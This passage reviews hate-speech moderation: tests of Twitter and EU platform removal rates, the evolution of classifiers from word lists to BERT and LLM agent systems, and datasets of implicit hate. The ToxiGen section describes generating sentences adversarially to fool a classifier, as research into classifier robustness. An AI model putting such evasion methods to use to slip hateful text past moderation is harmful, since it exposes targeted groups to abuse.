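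Almost all the search phrases used to find the tweets were open insults, which even a simple list of forbidden words would catch, and the associations had already reported each tweet, so recognising subtle hate speech was not the difficulty. Either nobody dealt with most of the reports in time, or Twitter reviewed them and decided that the tweets could stay. Better language software might have helped in the first case, by settling clear reports without a moderator, but not in the second.

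The test also cannot show that the shortage caused the low removal rate, because the associations had not run it before the lockdown. Their press release announced legal action against Twitter, so they had an interest in a low figure, and they chose both the tweets and the deadline. The sample left out any tweets that Twitter had removed before the associations could report them. The breakdown by type of hatred also contains a mistake somewhere, since its categories add up to 1,222 reported tweets. The 11.4% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how Twitter treated hate speech in general, though none of these problems makes it likely that Twitter removed most of the tweets the associations reported.

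The associations also found that the number of hateful tweets matching their phrases rose by more than 40%, from 3,278 in the six weeks before the lockdown to 4,715 in the six weeks after it began. Some of the increase may reflect more tweeting overall, because these figures are counts rather than shares of all tweets, and Twitter said in the same period that demand for its service had never been higher. The fixed list of phrases would also have missed new expressions, such as the anti-Asian slurs that appeared during the pandemic.

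The associations' attempt to test YouTube failed for a different reason. They found most of the hate there in the comments, which are not counted in the figure of 11.4 million removed videos. When they reported a comment, it disappeared from their own screen but remained visible to everyone else, so they could hardly check whether YouTube had removed it.

The associations sued to make Twitter reveal what resources it had devoted to moderation during the lockdown. In July 2021 a French court ordered the company to provide the number, nationality, location and languages of the people who moderated the French version of the platform. An appeals court in Paris upheld the order in January 2022, according to DW's *Twitter loses French court battle over hate speech* (2022). Twitter also had to pay €1,500 to each of the six groups that were by then parties to the case. The staffing figures would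 have helped to show whether a lack of moderators explained the test result, but the two sides were still in court over them nearly two years after the test.

### Slower reviews across Europe

A longer series of outside tests comes from the European Union. Under a voluntary code of conduct, organisations in most member states periodically report posts they consider illegal hate speech and record how the platforms respond. The European Commission used the same method in each round, so the results from before the pandemic can be compared with those from the years after it.

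The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020) was published in June 2020, in the middle of the shortage, but the organisations had done the work in late 2019. The first round after the moderators went home is in the 2021 report of the same title, and the next is in the 2022 report.

| Published | Posts reported between | Number of reports | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
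|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 4 November and 13 December 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 1 March and 14 April 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 28 March and 13 May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

Between the first two rounds, the platforms became slower and removed less, as one would expect if they were short of moderators. The removal rate fell most for the most serious posts. Platforms removed 83.5% of calls for murder or violence against a group in 2019 but only 69% in 2021, while the rate for defamatory words and pictures barely changed, from 57.8% to 55%. A change in the mix of platforms the organisations tested does not explain the lower average. If each platform's 2021 removal rate is applied to the 2019 mix of reports, the average is still about 63%.

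The explanation fits some platforms better than others. Facebook's removal rate fell from 87.6% to 70.2% and YouTube's from 79.7% to 58.8%. But Twitter's rose from 35.9% in 2019 to 49.8% in 2021, and it reviewed reports slightly faster, even though it had also sent people home and turned to automation. Instagram's removal rate rose too, though it reviewed reports much more slowly.

Twitter's removal rate in France in spring 2020 was less than a third of the 35.9% recorded in Europe in late 2019, which is the closest thing to a baseline for the French test. The comparison is rough because the European reports covered many countries and languages, and some came through special channels for trusted organisations, whose reports led to removal more often than ordinary users' reports. Still, it suggests that Twitter was already leaving most reported hate speech online before the pandemic and may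 have performed worse during the lockdown.

The Commission warns that its figures are not statistically representative, because some organisations joined or left between rounds and each chose which posts to report. The platforms also disputed some reports, including 12% of those Facebook received in 2021. Some of what the organisations recorded as failures to remove hate speech were therefore disagreements about what counts as hate speech.

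The 2022 results make the shortage an even less certain explanation. By then two years had passed since the moderators went home, and most of Facebook's had been able to work since May 2020. Yet the share of reports that platforms reviewed within a day fell by another 17 points, a larger drop than the one between 2019 and 2021. Facebook's share fell from 81.5% to 63.8% and Twitter's from 81.8% to 54.3%. PBS's *Twitter, other tech companies slip on removing hate speech, EU review says* discusses these figures alongside Elon Musk's staff cuts at Twitter, but the cuts came after the organisations had finished their tests. YouTube raised its removal rate from 58.8% to 90.4%. Something other than the closed offices was slowing the platforms by 2022, and it may already have contributed to the decline the Commission measured in 2021.

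## How classifiers moved from matching words to representing meaning

Facebook credited better language technology for much of the rise in its hate speech count in 2020. How far such technology can work without moderators depends on how well it can interpret a sentence. Two invented posts, "It's not a lie, Muslims are dirty" and "It's a lie, Muslims are not dirty", provide a simple test. They contain the same seven words, but the first is an attack that breaks Meta's rule and the second is counterspeech.

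### Lists and counts of words

In its early days, Facebook relied on simple filters that looked for words such as profanities, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* with Schroepfer. Such a filter treats the two posts alike because they contain the same words.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, showed how imprecise a word list can be. They used a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, compiled by the website Hatebase, and found 33,458 Twitter users who had tweeted them. From those users' 85.4 million tweets, they randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The majority chose hate speech for 5% of the tweets and offensive language for 76%, so the list would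 have had a precision of about 5% as a hate speech detector. Some of its terms, such as "bird" and "charlie", are rarely hateful.

The next generation of classifiers learned from labelled posts how much each word should count. The program turns a post into a row of numbers x₁ to xₙ, one for each word in its vocabulary, which record how often the word occurs. Logistic regression then gives each word a weight w, adds everything up with a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1:

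p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Suppose b is −2 and the weights are 1.2 for "Muslims", 1.8 for "dirty", −0.4 for "lie", −0.3 for "not" and zero for the rest. The sum for the attack is 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.57. The denial contains the same words, so it also gets 0.57, and no weights would give the two different probabilities.

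Most such classifiers use a refinement called TF-IDF, which multiplies each word's count by a number that is larger for rarer words. In its simplest form, this multiplier is the logarithm of the ratio of all posts to posts containing the word. Among 24,802 tweets, a word that appears in 50 of them gets a multiplier of 6.2, and a word that appears in half of them gets 0.7. This keeps common words from outweighing informative ones, but the two test posts still get identical scores.

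Counting phrases as well as single words does separate the attack from the denial. Only the attack contains "are dirty", and only the denial contains "not dirty". If the first phrase has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1.5, the attack's probability rises to 0.79 and the denial's falls to 0.23. But the program treats every phrase as a separate item, so learning about "not dirty" doesn't help it with "not filthy" or "not remotely dirty", and it needs labelled examples of each.

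Davidson and colleagues built a classifier of this type, with TF-IDF weights for phrases of up to three words. They added grammatical patterns, a sentiment score, readability measures, and counts of features such as hashtags and links. A separate logistic regression estimated the probability of each class, and the classifier chose the class with the highest probability. Overall precision was 0.91 and recall was 0.90, but for hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61.

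The gap arises because hate speech was so rare in the data. The published dataset contains 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 that are neither. At a recall of 61%, the classifier recognised about 870 of the hateful tweets. It mislabelled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech, but that was about 960 tweets, more than the number of hateful tweets it recognised. These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, since Davidson and colleagues trained the final version on the entire dataset and then tested it on the same tweets.

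They nevertheless considered the three classes an improvement. Much earlier work had put hate speech and offensive language into one class, which makes a classifier look more accurate but treats everyone who swears or quotes a rap lyric as a hate speaker. A platform that permits swearing needs to distinguish the two. Arora, Nakov and colleagues (2021) note in *Detecting Harmful Content on Online Platforms* that the three-class dataset became one of the most widely used in the field. Researchers have therefore tried each later generation of software on it.

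### One vector per word

A program that only counts words treats "dirty" and "filthy" as unrelated. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe address this by representing each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, derived from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Since people use "dirty" and "filthy" in similar contexts, the two words get similar vectors. A classifier trained on labelled examples that include "dirty" but not "filthy" can then respond to both.

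In *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection*, Malik, Pang and colleagues (2022) tested GloVe vectors that represent each word with 100 numbers and were learned from two billion tweets. The tweets didn't need to be labeled, which was a great advantage in a field where labels are scarce.

The simplest way to represent a whole post is to average the vectors of its words. An average does not depend on word order, so the attack and the denial again look the same. Researchers therefore fed the vectors into neural networks that take order into account. Some scan a few neighbouring words at a time, and others process the post word by word while keeping a running summary. Both kinds can in principle tell the two posts apart.

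But the vectors don't encode how "not" changes the meaning of the words around it, so the network has to learn this from the labelled posts alone. The vector for "dirty" is the same in the attack, in the denial and in "dirty dishes". That may be why fixed vectors did not consistently beat word counts in the comparison by Malik and colleagues.

### Vectors that depend on context

A contextual encoder computes a new vector for each word in each post. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention.

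BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts with a fixed vector, much like GloVe's, and BERT adds to it a second vector that encodes the token's position. Attention by itself ignores order, so without the position vectors the encoder could not distinguish the test posts any better than a word count can.

Attention then mixes information between tokens. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, and the better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the new vector. If Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of the whole post, and d is the length of a key, the formula is:

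attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose each word is one token, and the query for "dirty" in the denial has a score of 2 with "not", 1 with "Muslims", 1 with itself and 0 with each of the other four words. The weight on "not" is then e² / (e² + 2e + 4), or 44%. In the attack, "not" comes five words before "dirty" and belongs to "a lie", so its score might be 0, which would make its weight about 10%. The new vector for "dirty" therefore includes much more of "not" in the denial than in the attack.

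The smaller of the two main versions of BERT has 12 layers, each of which performs 12 such operations in parallel on the output of the layer before. Its vectors have 768 numbers, and it has 110 million adjustable parameters. The design does not guarantee that the model will give "not" much weight when it processes "dirty", because the matrices that determine the scores start out random and training has to make them useful.

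Most of that training needs no labels. During pre-training, the program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, and the network has to predict them from the words on both sides. The program usually replaces a chosen token with a blank, but it inserts a random token in a tenth of cases and leaves the original in another tenth, because real posts will contain no blanks. To fill the gap in "the plates were not clean, they were ___", a network must have learned something about how "not" works. BERT's pre-training used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and included a second task of judging whether one sentence really followed another.

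The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the network to hate speech with labelled posts:

1. The program puts a special marker at the start of each post. After the last layer, the marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole post.
2. A new layer turns those 768 numbers into one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With Davidson's three classes this adds 2,304 weights to the 110 million.
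3. The program computes the error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If a hateful tweet gets a 20% probability of being hateful, the error is 1.61, and at 90% it is 0.11.
4. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly, including the pre-trained ones, to reduce the error, and repeats the process with further posts.

In *BERT*, fine-tuning for each task tested took at most an hour on a specialised Google processor. Fine-tuning also works with modest amounts of data, which suits hate-speech detection because its datasets are often small. Arora and colleagues cite a survey of 64 datasets of abusive language in which half contained fewer than 5,000 posts. A dataset of that size can be enough to teach a network which posts people call hateful if the network already represents English, but it is far too small to teach the network English.

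### What fine-tuning added

Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2019), in *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned BERT on 80% of Davidson's tweets and tested it on 10% that they had held back. They report F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 across the three classes, weighted by class size, was 0.91 for plain BERT and 0.92 for a version with an additional network on top, compared with 0.90 for the 2017 classifier. Yet the better version labelled 63% of the hateful tweets as merely offensive, so its recall for hate speech was at most 37%, well below the older classifier's 61%. The comparison is a little unfair because the older classifier had already been trained on the tweets it labelled. It still shows that an average dominated by offensive tweets is a poor measure of how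 well a classifier detects hate speech, which made up only 142 of the 2,475 test tweets.

Mozafari and colleagues blamed the labels for many of these errors and argued that what BERT had learned about English in general let it classify the tweets more accurately than the workers had. There is some support for this, since Davidson and colleagues had themselves suspected that workers skimmed some tweets, and cited a complaint about curiosity that was labelled as hate speech. But a handful of examples can't show how many of the 63% were the workers' mistakes.

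Malik and colleagues compared 14 models on Davidson's tweets and two other Twitter datasets. They scored the models by macro F1, an average that counts each class equally, so that hate speech weighs as much as offensive language. The table gives the best macro F1 for each generation of software.

| | Davidson's data (3 classes) | 100,000 tweets (4 classes) | 32,000 tweets (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
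| Word counts with TF-IDF | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Fixed word vectors (GloVe) | 0.69 | 0.63 | below 0.81 |
| Contextual encoders | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Encoders scored higher in every comparison, by 0.04 to 0.09, but the gain can be much larger. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 10,944 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Word counts reached a macro F1 of 0.56, while RoBERTa, an encoder that improves on BERT's training, reached 0.81. Accuracy rose only from 89.7% to 93.1%, which hides most of the improvement because 89% of the sentences were not hateful.

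How researchers define the classes also affects the size of the gain. Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025) compared 38 models in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*. On a combination of three datasets, RoBERTa reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the best model based on word counts and about 87% for the best with fixed vectors. But they merged hate speech and offensive language into one class. Tweets labelled only as offensive in Davidson's dataset make up 69% of the posts in that class, so a model can do well by recognising swear words, and it's unsurprising that word counts came within three points of RoBERTa.

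Classifiers still have trouble separating hateful posts from offensive ones. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tested current models on HateXplain, another dataset with three classes, and all four models examined in detail scored lowest on offensive posts. The best commercial large language model classified 42% of them as hate speech. BERT made the opposite error in 2019, which suggests that the models draw the line in different places, and perhaps that the labels are inconsistent. Small encoders remain competitive. In *PersonaHate* (2026), one with 184 million parameters came within 1.1 F1 points of the large language model Claude Opus 4.6 on average across four tests.

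### Facebook's systems in 2020 and 2021

Facebook was already using contextual encoders when it sent its moderators home, though not yet the ones it later publicised most. In spring 2019, it had begun letting software remove hate speech without review in limited cases. Facebook AI's *AI advances to better detect hate speech* (2020) reports that by 12 May 2020 the company had recently deployed XLM, an encoder trained on several languages at once. It was still working towards using XLM's successor, XLM-R, to help reviewers analyse possible hate speech. Facebook AI's *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020) reports that by November XLM-R was part of the hate speech classifiers on both Facebook and Instagram.

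*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes XLM-R, which applies BERT's method to 100 languages and was trained on more than two terabytes of web text. All the languages share one network, and sentences with the same meaning tend to get similar vectors whatever their language. A classifier fine-tuned on labelled posts in Hindi can therefore work to some extent in Spanish or Bulgarian.

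Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy averaged 80.9% across 15 languages, 14.6 points above multilingual BERT. This is strong evidence that training in one language can transfer to others, but the task was not detecting hate speech, where slurs and allusions may have no counterpart in English. Adding languages can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 71.8% to 67.7% when the researchers expanded an earlier model of fixed size from 7 languages to 100. A larger network could offset this loss, and the full XLM-R has 550 million parameters. Even so, people posted on Facebook in more than 160 languages, according to Facebook AI's *XLM-R*, so dozens were not among the 100.

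Running larger encoders on billions of posts takes a lot of computation, partly because attention compares every token with every other. Facebook AI's *How Facebook uses super-efficient AI models to detect hate speech* (2020) gives the example of a text that grows from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which raises the number of comparisons from 16 million to 64 million. Wang, Li and colleagues' *Linformer* (2020) slows this growth by multiplying the keys and values by additional learned matrices, which compress them from one row per token to a fixed number of rows. With 256 rows, 4,000 tokens require about one million comparisons and 8,000 require about two million.

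This works because the table of attention weights contains a lot of redundancy, so a smaller table can approximate it well. Wang and colleagues found that the Linformer performed about as well as a standard transformer. A standard transformer needs only about 900 comparisons for a 30-word post, so the Linformer would help most with long posts, or when the system analyses a post together with other material.

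The third system, the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer (RIO), concerns the choice of training examples. Engineers normally train a classifier on a fixed dataset, choose the version with the best precision and recall, and only then find out how it performs on the platform. A classifier chosen this way might catch posts that hardly anyone sees and miss those that spread. RIO was meant to measure how well the deployed system kept hate speech from users, and to use that result as a reward signal for choosing the training data, the inputs and the design of the network.

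Only the first of these parts was running in November 2020, according to Facebook AI's *Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020). It was a sampler that estimated which training examples would produce the best classifier, which let Facebook concentrate on violations that its existing models had missed. People still had to label the missed posts. Facebook was still preparing the components for choosing the inputs and the design.

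Facebook based its claims for the three systems on its quarterly enforcement figures. Hate speech removals rose from 22.1 million in the third quarter of 2020 to 26.9 million in the fourth. Schroepfer attributed the rise largely to better detection in languages such as Spanish and Arabic, and credited a set of technologies including the Linformer and RIO. According to TechBriefly's *Facebook showcases AI advances in content moderation* (2021), the company said in August 2021 that RIO had helped to reduce hate speech significantly in the first half of that year.

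These claims may be true, but Facebook did not publish a comparison of the same posts with and without the new systems. Facebook deployed RIO at the end of September 2020, and Wang and colleagues published the Linformer only in June, so neither can account for much of the jump in the second quarter, when the moderators were away. All three systems were in use by March 2021, when Facebook's employees still estimated that automatic removal dealt with only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech.

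### What the encoder has to work with

A text encoder computes its score from the words it receives. The earlier example "Since they moved in, I wash my hands after touching the door" produces the same vectors whether "they" are a Muslim family or decorators who leave wet paint behind. Pre-training helps with the meaning of words, but it can't supply facts missing from the text, and hate speech without hateful words often depends on such facts.

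Facebook's classifiers also used the reactions and comments a post received, but these accumulate only after people have seen the post, so they are of little use for stopping it immediately. A separate system combined text with images, which mattered because a substantial share of the hate speech on Facebook was in photos or videos. During 2020, Facebook's engineers worked on analysing comments together with the posts they answered. Schroepfer gave the example of "This is great news", which means something different under a birth announcement than under news of a death.

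Whatever its inputs, an encoder learns from fine-tuning to reproduce the labels without being given the rule that the labellers followed. The workers in Davidson's study tended to call racist and homophobic slurs hateful but sexist ones merely offensive. An encoder that matched their labels perfectly would do the same, even on a platform that prohibits attacks on women just as strictly. If the rule changed, the encoder would keep reproducing the old decisions until people had labelled enough posts under the new rule to retrain it. After Meta relaxed its policy in January 2025, for example, an encoder fine-tuned on the previous year's decisions would still have flagged the claim that most migrants are thieves.

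## Hateful messages without hateful words

Implicit hate speech attacks a group by insinuation, stereotype, irony, metaphor or code, without a slur or an open threat. The earlier example "Since they moved in, I wash my hands after touching the door" insinuates that the new neighbours are dirty. Its author could convey the same idea with a stereotype ("You know how those people keep house"), irony ("The stairwell has never smelled so fresh") or a metaphor ("The mould has reached the second floor"). If the author's friends have agreed to call Muslims "decorators", then "The decorators have been in the stairwell again" is a coded insult that outsiders won't notice.

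Indirect wording is common, partly because it lets writers deny what they meant. Becker and Troschke, in a chapter of *Challenges and Perspectives of Hate Speech Research* (Strippel, Paasch-Colberg and colleagues, 2023), cite an analysis of 304 comments that likened Israel to Nazi Germany on two newspaper sites. Only one comment made the comparison explicitly.

### How a reader recovers the meaning

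Becker and Troschke distinguish three kinds of knowledge that a reader needs: knowledge of the language, of the context and of the world. Suppose the remark about the door is a comment on a local news story about a Muslim family moving into a block of flats. A reader might work out its meaning as follows:

1. Knowledge of the language gives the literal meaning. "Since" hints that the move is the reason for the washing, and "they" must refer to people the comment doesn't name.
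2. The context supplies those people. The story is about a Muslim family, so "they" are probably that family.
3. The reader fills a gap in the reasoning. A door that the neighbours have touched is a reason to wash only if the neighbours are dirty.
4. Knowledge of the world connects this idea to an old stereotype about Muslims, which makes it more likely that the author means the group and not just one family.
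5. The reader considers harmless explanations, such as wet paint or, in the spring of 2020, a virus. When a comment has two possible meanings, Becker and Troschke's labellers choose the more likely one, to avoid false positives.
6. A moderator can then apply Meta's rule, which the comment breaks if the hostile reading is right.

According to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), researchers have mostly tested detection without giving the software any context.

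### Tweets from hate groups

ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues built the best-known collection of implicit hate speech for *Latent Hatred* (2021). They gathered 4.7 million tweets, posted between 2015 and 2017, from the timelines of prominent American hate groups. They kept tweets containing words typical of each group's ideology, then removed those that Davidson's 2017 classifier labeled offensive and those containing listed swear words or slurs. In the finished collection, only 3.2% of the hateful tweets contain swearing, compared with 69.8% in Davidson's dataset.

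Three online workers labelled each of about 19,100 tweets, and the majority classed 4,909 as implicit hate. Trained research assistants then sorted these into six types and discarded 756 that they didn't consider hateful. Some types were rare, so the researchers added examples, which brought the total to 6,346. The table shows each type's share of that total and how often the best model of 2021 misclassified it as harmless speech.

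| Type | Share | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance: white people are the real victims of racism | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| Incitement: praise for a hate group, its ideology or its power | 20.0% | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 17.9% | 23.3% |
| Inferiority: a group is worth less than others | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| Irony | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| Veiled threats, including threats to a group's rights | 10.5% | 5.5% |

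That model, a version of BERT, reached an F1 of 0.70 for implicit hate. Its training data included extra tweets that the researchers had reworded by machine-translating them into Russian and back. Plain BERT reached 0.69, and the best classifier based on word counts reached 0.64. Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, reached 0.55 without any training on these tweets.

The model rarely missed irony, though it ought to be among the hardest types to detect. The likely reason is how the tweets entered the collection, which originally had only 134 ironic tweets, 57 veiled threats and 241 claims of inferiority. To find more of all three, the researchers picked tweets that a BERT classifier had already assigned to these types and added posts from two other datasets. They acknowledged that the tweets picked this way might be easier to classify and that the added posts might contain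 features that reveal their type. The model missed these three types less often than any others.

The researchers also examined 100 hateful tweets that the model had missed. A quarter depended on how they framed a person or group, such as a headline that stressed the religion of convicted criminals. Another 19% relied on an unstated connection, as in "I like him and he's white". Coded symbols and irony each appeared in 15%.

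### Sentences written by a language model

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate the examples in *ToxiGen*. They collected harmless and hateful sentences about 13 minority groups and gave GPT-3 several of one kind at a time. After a series of harmless sentences about Muslims, it usually produced another harmless one, and a hateful series tended to produce more hate. GPT-3 generated 274,186 sentences this way, about half of each kind, and 98.2% of all the sentences contain no slur or swear word.

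In one earlier dataset, over 93% of mentions of Jewish people were in toxic posts, so a classifier could do well by treating the group's name as a sign of toxicity. ToxiGen's equal numbers make the name alone almost useless as a clue.

For 14,174 of the sentences, the researchers also made GPT-3 write against a classifier. When choosing each next word, the program combined two probabilities with equal weight:

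score = 0.5 × log(probability of the word) + 0.5 × log(probability of the wrong verdict)

The first probability comes from GPT-3 and keeps the sentence fluent. The second comes from the classifier and favours words that make a hateful sentence look harmless, or a harmless one hateful. Measured against human ratings, 26.4% of these sentences fooled the classifier, compared with 16.8% of those GPT-3 wrote without this step.

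ToxiGen is large, but its labels are not always reliable, because each sentence takes its label from the examples in GPT-3's prompt. In a check of 125 ordinary sentences, people agreed with 95.2% of the harmless labels but only 67.7% of the hateful ones.

The researchers then trained HateBERT, an encoder adapted to abusive language, on ToxiGen. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's human-checked sentences, but only from 0.60 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred's tweets. The collections differ in subject and labelling, which explains some of the gap. But if HateBERT had learned to recover implied meanings in general, it should have improved much more on the tweets. It probably learned mostly how GPT-3 writes hateful sentences.

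### Coded terms

Coded terms are hard in a different way because the reader has to know what they stand for. Some users have turned "Skype", the name of a calling service, into a slur. In politics, a dog whistle is an expression that sounds ordinary to most people but carries a second message for insiders. *IYKYK* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023) asked a large language model for the hidden meanings of terms from a glossary of 300 dog whistles. The model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is.

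Large language models are now much better than older software at detecting coded language. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports a test on Chinese texts, not all of them hateful, in which GPT-5.4 received a list of the ways people disguise meaning. It correctly judged whether a text contained coded language in 84.3% of cases, while the older trained classifiers stayed below 68.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 80.5% with the best competing list, so most of the advantage came from the model and not from the list. It located only 62% of the coded expressions themselves. A code that a few friends invented last week, like "decorators", would be even harder to find, since no training text explains it.

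### Sorting posts by what they leave out

Two systems from 2026 try to supply what an implicit post leaves unsaid. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, built one called FAID, which sorts posts by the information a reader would need. A small BERT model receives definitions of three categories, the post, and a sentence with a blank. The word it predicts for the blank decides the category, and each category has its own procedure:

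- Shallow posts carry their meaning on the surface. A similar BERT model labels them as hateful or harmless in about 0.03 seconds.
- Targeted posts contain a clue to a particular person, place or event, as in "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in." GPT-4 writes a neutral explanation, which the system attaches to the post. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples then gives all targeted posts provisional labels. The system trains a chain of further models on successive portions of these posts, and each model labels the portions it has not just learned from. A final classifier learns only from the posts on which these models agree.
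- Context-dependent posts are ambiguous without background. GPT-4 judges them with a "playbook" of rules for inferring what is missing, which four agents (copies of the model with different instructions) develop from ten labelled posts. One agent judges a post, another criticises its reasoning, a third merges the proposed changes to the rules, and a fourth rejects changes that fit only that post. The system keeps the new rules if the first agent then gets the post right.

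FAID correctly labelled 69.6% of the test tweets from Latent Hatred, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4 with a simple prompt and a few examples. On SBIC, a collection of Reddit and Twitter posts, the figures were 82.3% and 75.4%. FAID took 1.8 seconds per SBIC post, compared with 6.4 seconds for DuPL, a system in which agents argue over possible hateful elements.

DuPL nevertheless had the higher F1 on Latent Hatred. Accuracy and F1 together give a rough estimate of how many hateful tweets each system caught. DuPL's scores are possible only if at least 47% of the test tweets were hateful. If half were, the estimates are as follows.

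| Latent Hatred | Accuracy | F1 | Hateful tweets caught | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 64.5% | 0.66 | 69% | 40% |
| DuPL | 66.9% | 0.74 | 94% | 60% |
| FAID | 69.6% | 0.71 | 76% | 37% |

On this estimate, FAID improves on the simple prompt in both respects, whereas DuPL catches more hate speech largely by flagging more tweets overall. But even FAID flags more than a third of harmless tweets, too many for any platform to use it without human review.

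It is also unclear how much of FAID's gain comes from better interpretation, because its procedure for targeted posts learns from the test tweets, though not their labels, and the simple prompt does not. A platform could do the same with incoming posts but would have to keep retraining. The choice of language model matters at least as much as the design. With Gemini 2.5 in place of GPT-4, FAID's accuracy on Latent Hatred fell to 61.5%, lower than GPT-4's with a simple prompt.

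BERT sorts the tweets well, since accuracy rose only to 70.1% when people assigned the categories instead. FAID did worst on the shallow tweets, which were supposed to be easy, with an accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 81.2% for targeted tweets and 68.1% for context-dependent ones. When Wang and colleagues used the playbook method on the shallow tweets as well, accuracy on them rose to 71.0%. The fast procedure saves time but is less accurate, and posts that seem to need no interpretation may still need it.

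### Advice from simulated communities

In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) observe that human moderators often miss veiled attacks on groups they don't belong to. In their system, a moderating agent can consult another agent that represents the group in question. Both agents run on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The moderating agent receives a post and the name of the group it concerns. It answers "hate speech", "not hate speech" or "unsure", gives its reasons, and indicates whether to seek advice. If so, the system runs five Wikipedia searches and uses the results to create a community agent. For a post that calls for a return to how things once were in the American South, the articles would cover slavery and racial segregation. The community agent assesses the post, and the moderating agent combines this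 assessment with its own.

The researchers tested the system on 600 sentences from the human-labelled part of ToxiGen, 100 for each of six groups. They compared it with three ways of prompting the same model: a plain question, a question with examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences flagged and the share of harmless ones not flagged.

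| ToxiGen, average of six groups | Hateful sentences caught | Harmless sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 42.2% | 2.3% | 70.0% |
| Question with examples | 51.3% | 3.5% | 73.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.3% | 4.5% | 77.4% |
| Community agents | 75.0% | 3.1% | 86.0% |

The system caught far more hate than any of the prompts and flagged fewer harmless sentences than step-by-step reasoning did. To isolate the effect of the advice, Gajewska and colleagues also ran the moderating agent alone. It caught only 35% of the hateful sentences on average, and none of those about LGBTQ people. This was worse than the plain question, so the agent may flag fewer sentences when its instructions mention advice that it doesn't receive. The gain of 16 points over step-by-step reasoning is therefore a better measure of what the system adds than the gain of 40 points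 over the agent alone.

That gain may shrink in practice. The researchers told the system which group each sentence concerned, but a platform's software would have to identify the group itself, and implicit posts often conceal their target. Each community agent is only a language model given some Wikipedia articles, and nobody from the six groups took part in its decisions. Some of the system's errors had little to do with missing facts. It did not flag a remark that most staff at cinema snack counters are Asian, or a question asking women why they are still fighting when they can already vote. To recognise these as attacks, a reader has to notice that the first ties an ethnic group to low-status work and the second belittles a cause.

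### Better understanding or familiar cues?

A system can score well on one collection by learning its peculiarities, as HateBERT probably did with ToxiGen. Training a model on one collection and testing it on another is a fairer test of understanding. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, using encoders with up to seven billion parameters, most of them derived from large language models. The encoders beat the best earlier methods by at most 1.1 points of macro F1 within a single collection, but by as much as 20.35 points across collections. The 20.35-point gain is the best case, but it is good evidence of progress because cues found only in the training collection can't produce it.

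Supplying background knowledge has had mixed results. ElSherief and colleagues added facts from two databases to BERT and saw no improvement. Cheremetiev and colleagues gave a BERT classifier a neutral explanation of each tweet, written by a language model, along with information about the tweet's emotions, and its performance improved only slightly. The community agents' advice seems to have helped much more, perhaps because a large language model can reason about the facts it receives, while a small classifier only matches a longer text to its labels.

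Large language models also rely on cues. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) took sentences from both collections and changed only the name of the group. In one example, the model gave a sentence a hate score of 0.88 when it was about Black people and 0.69 when it was about white people. In tests with GPT-3.5 on Latent Hatred, the scores for versions of the same sentence typically differed from their average by about a third of the scale.

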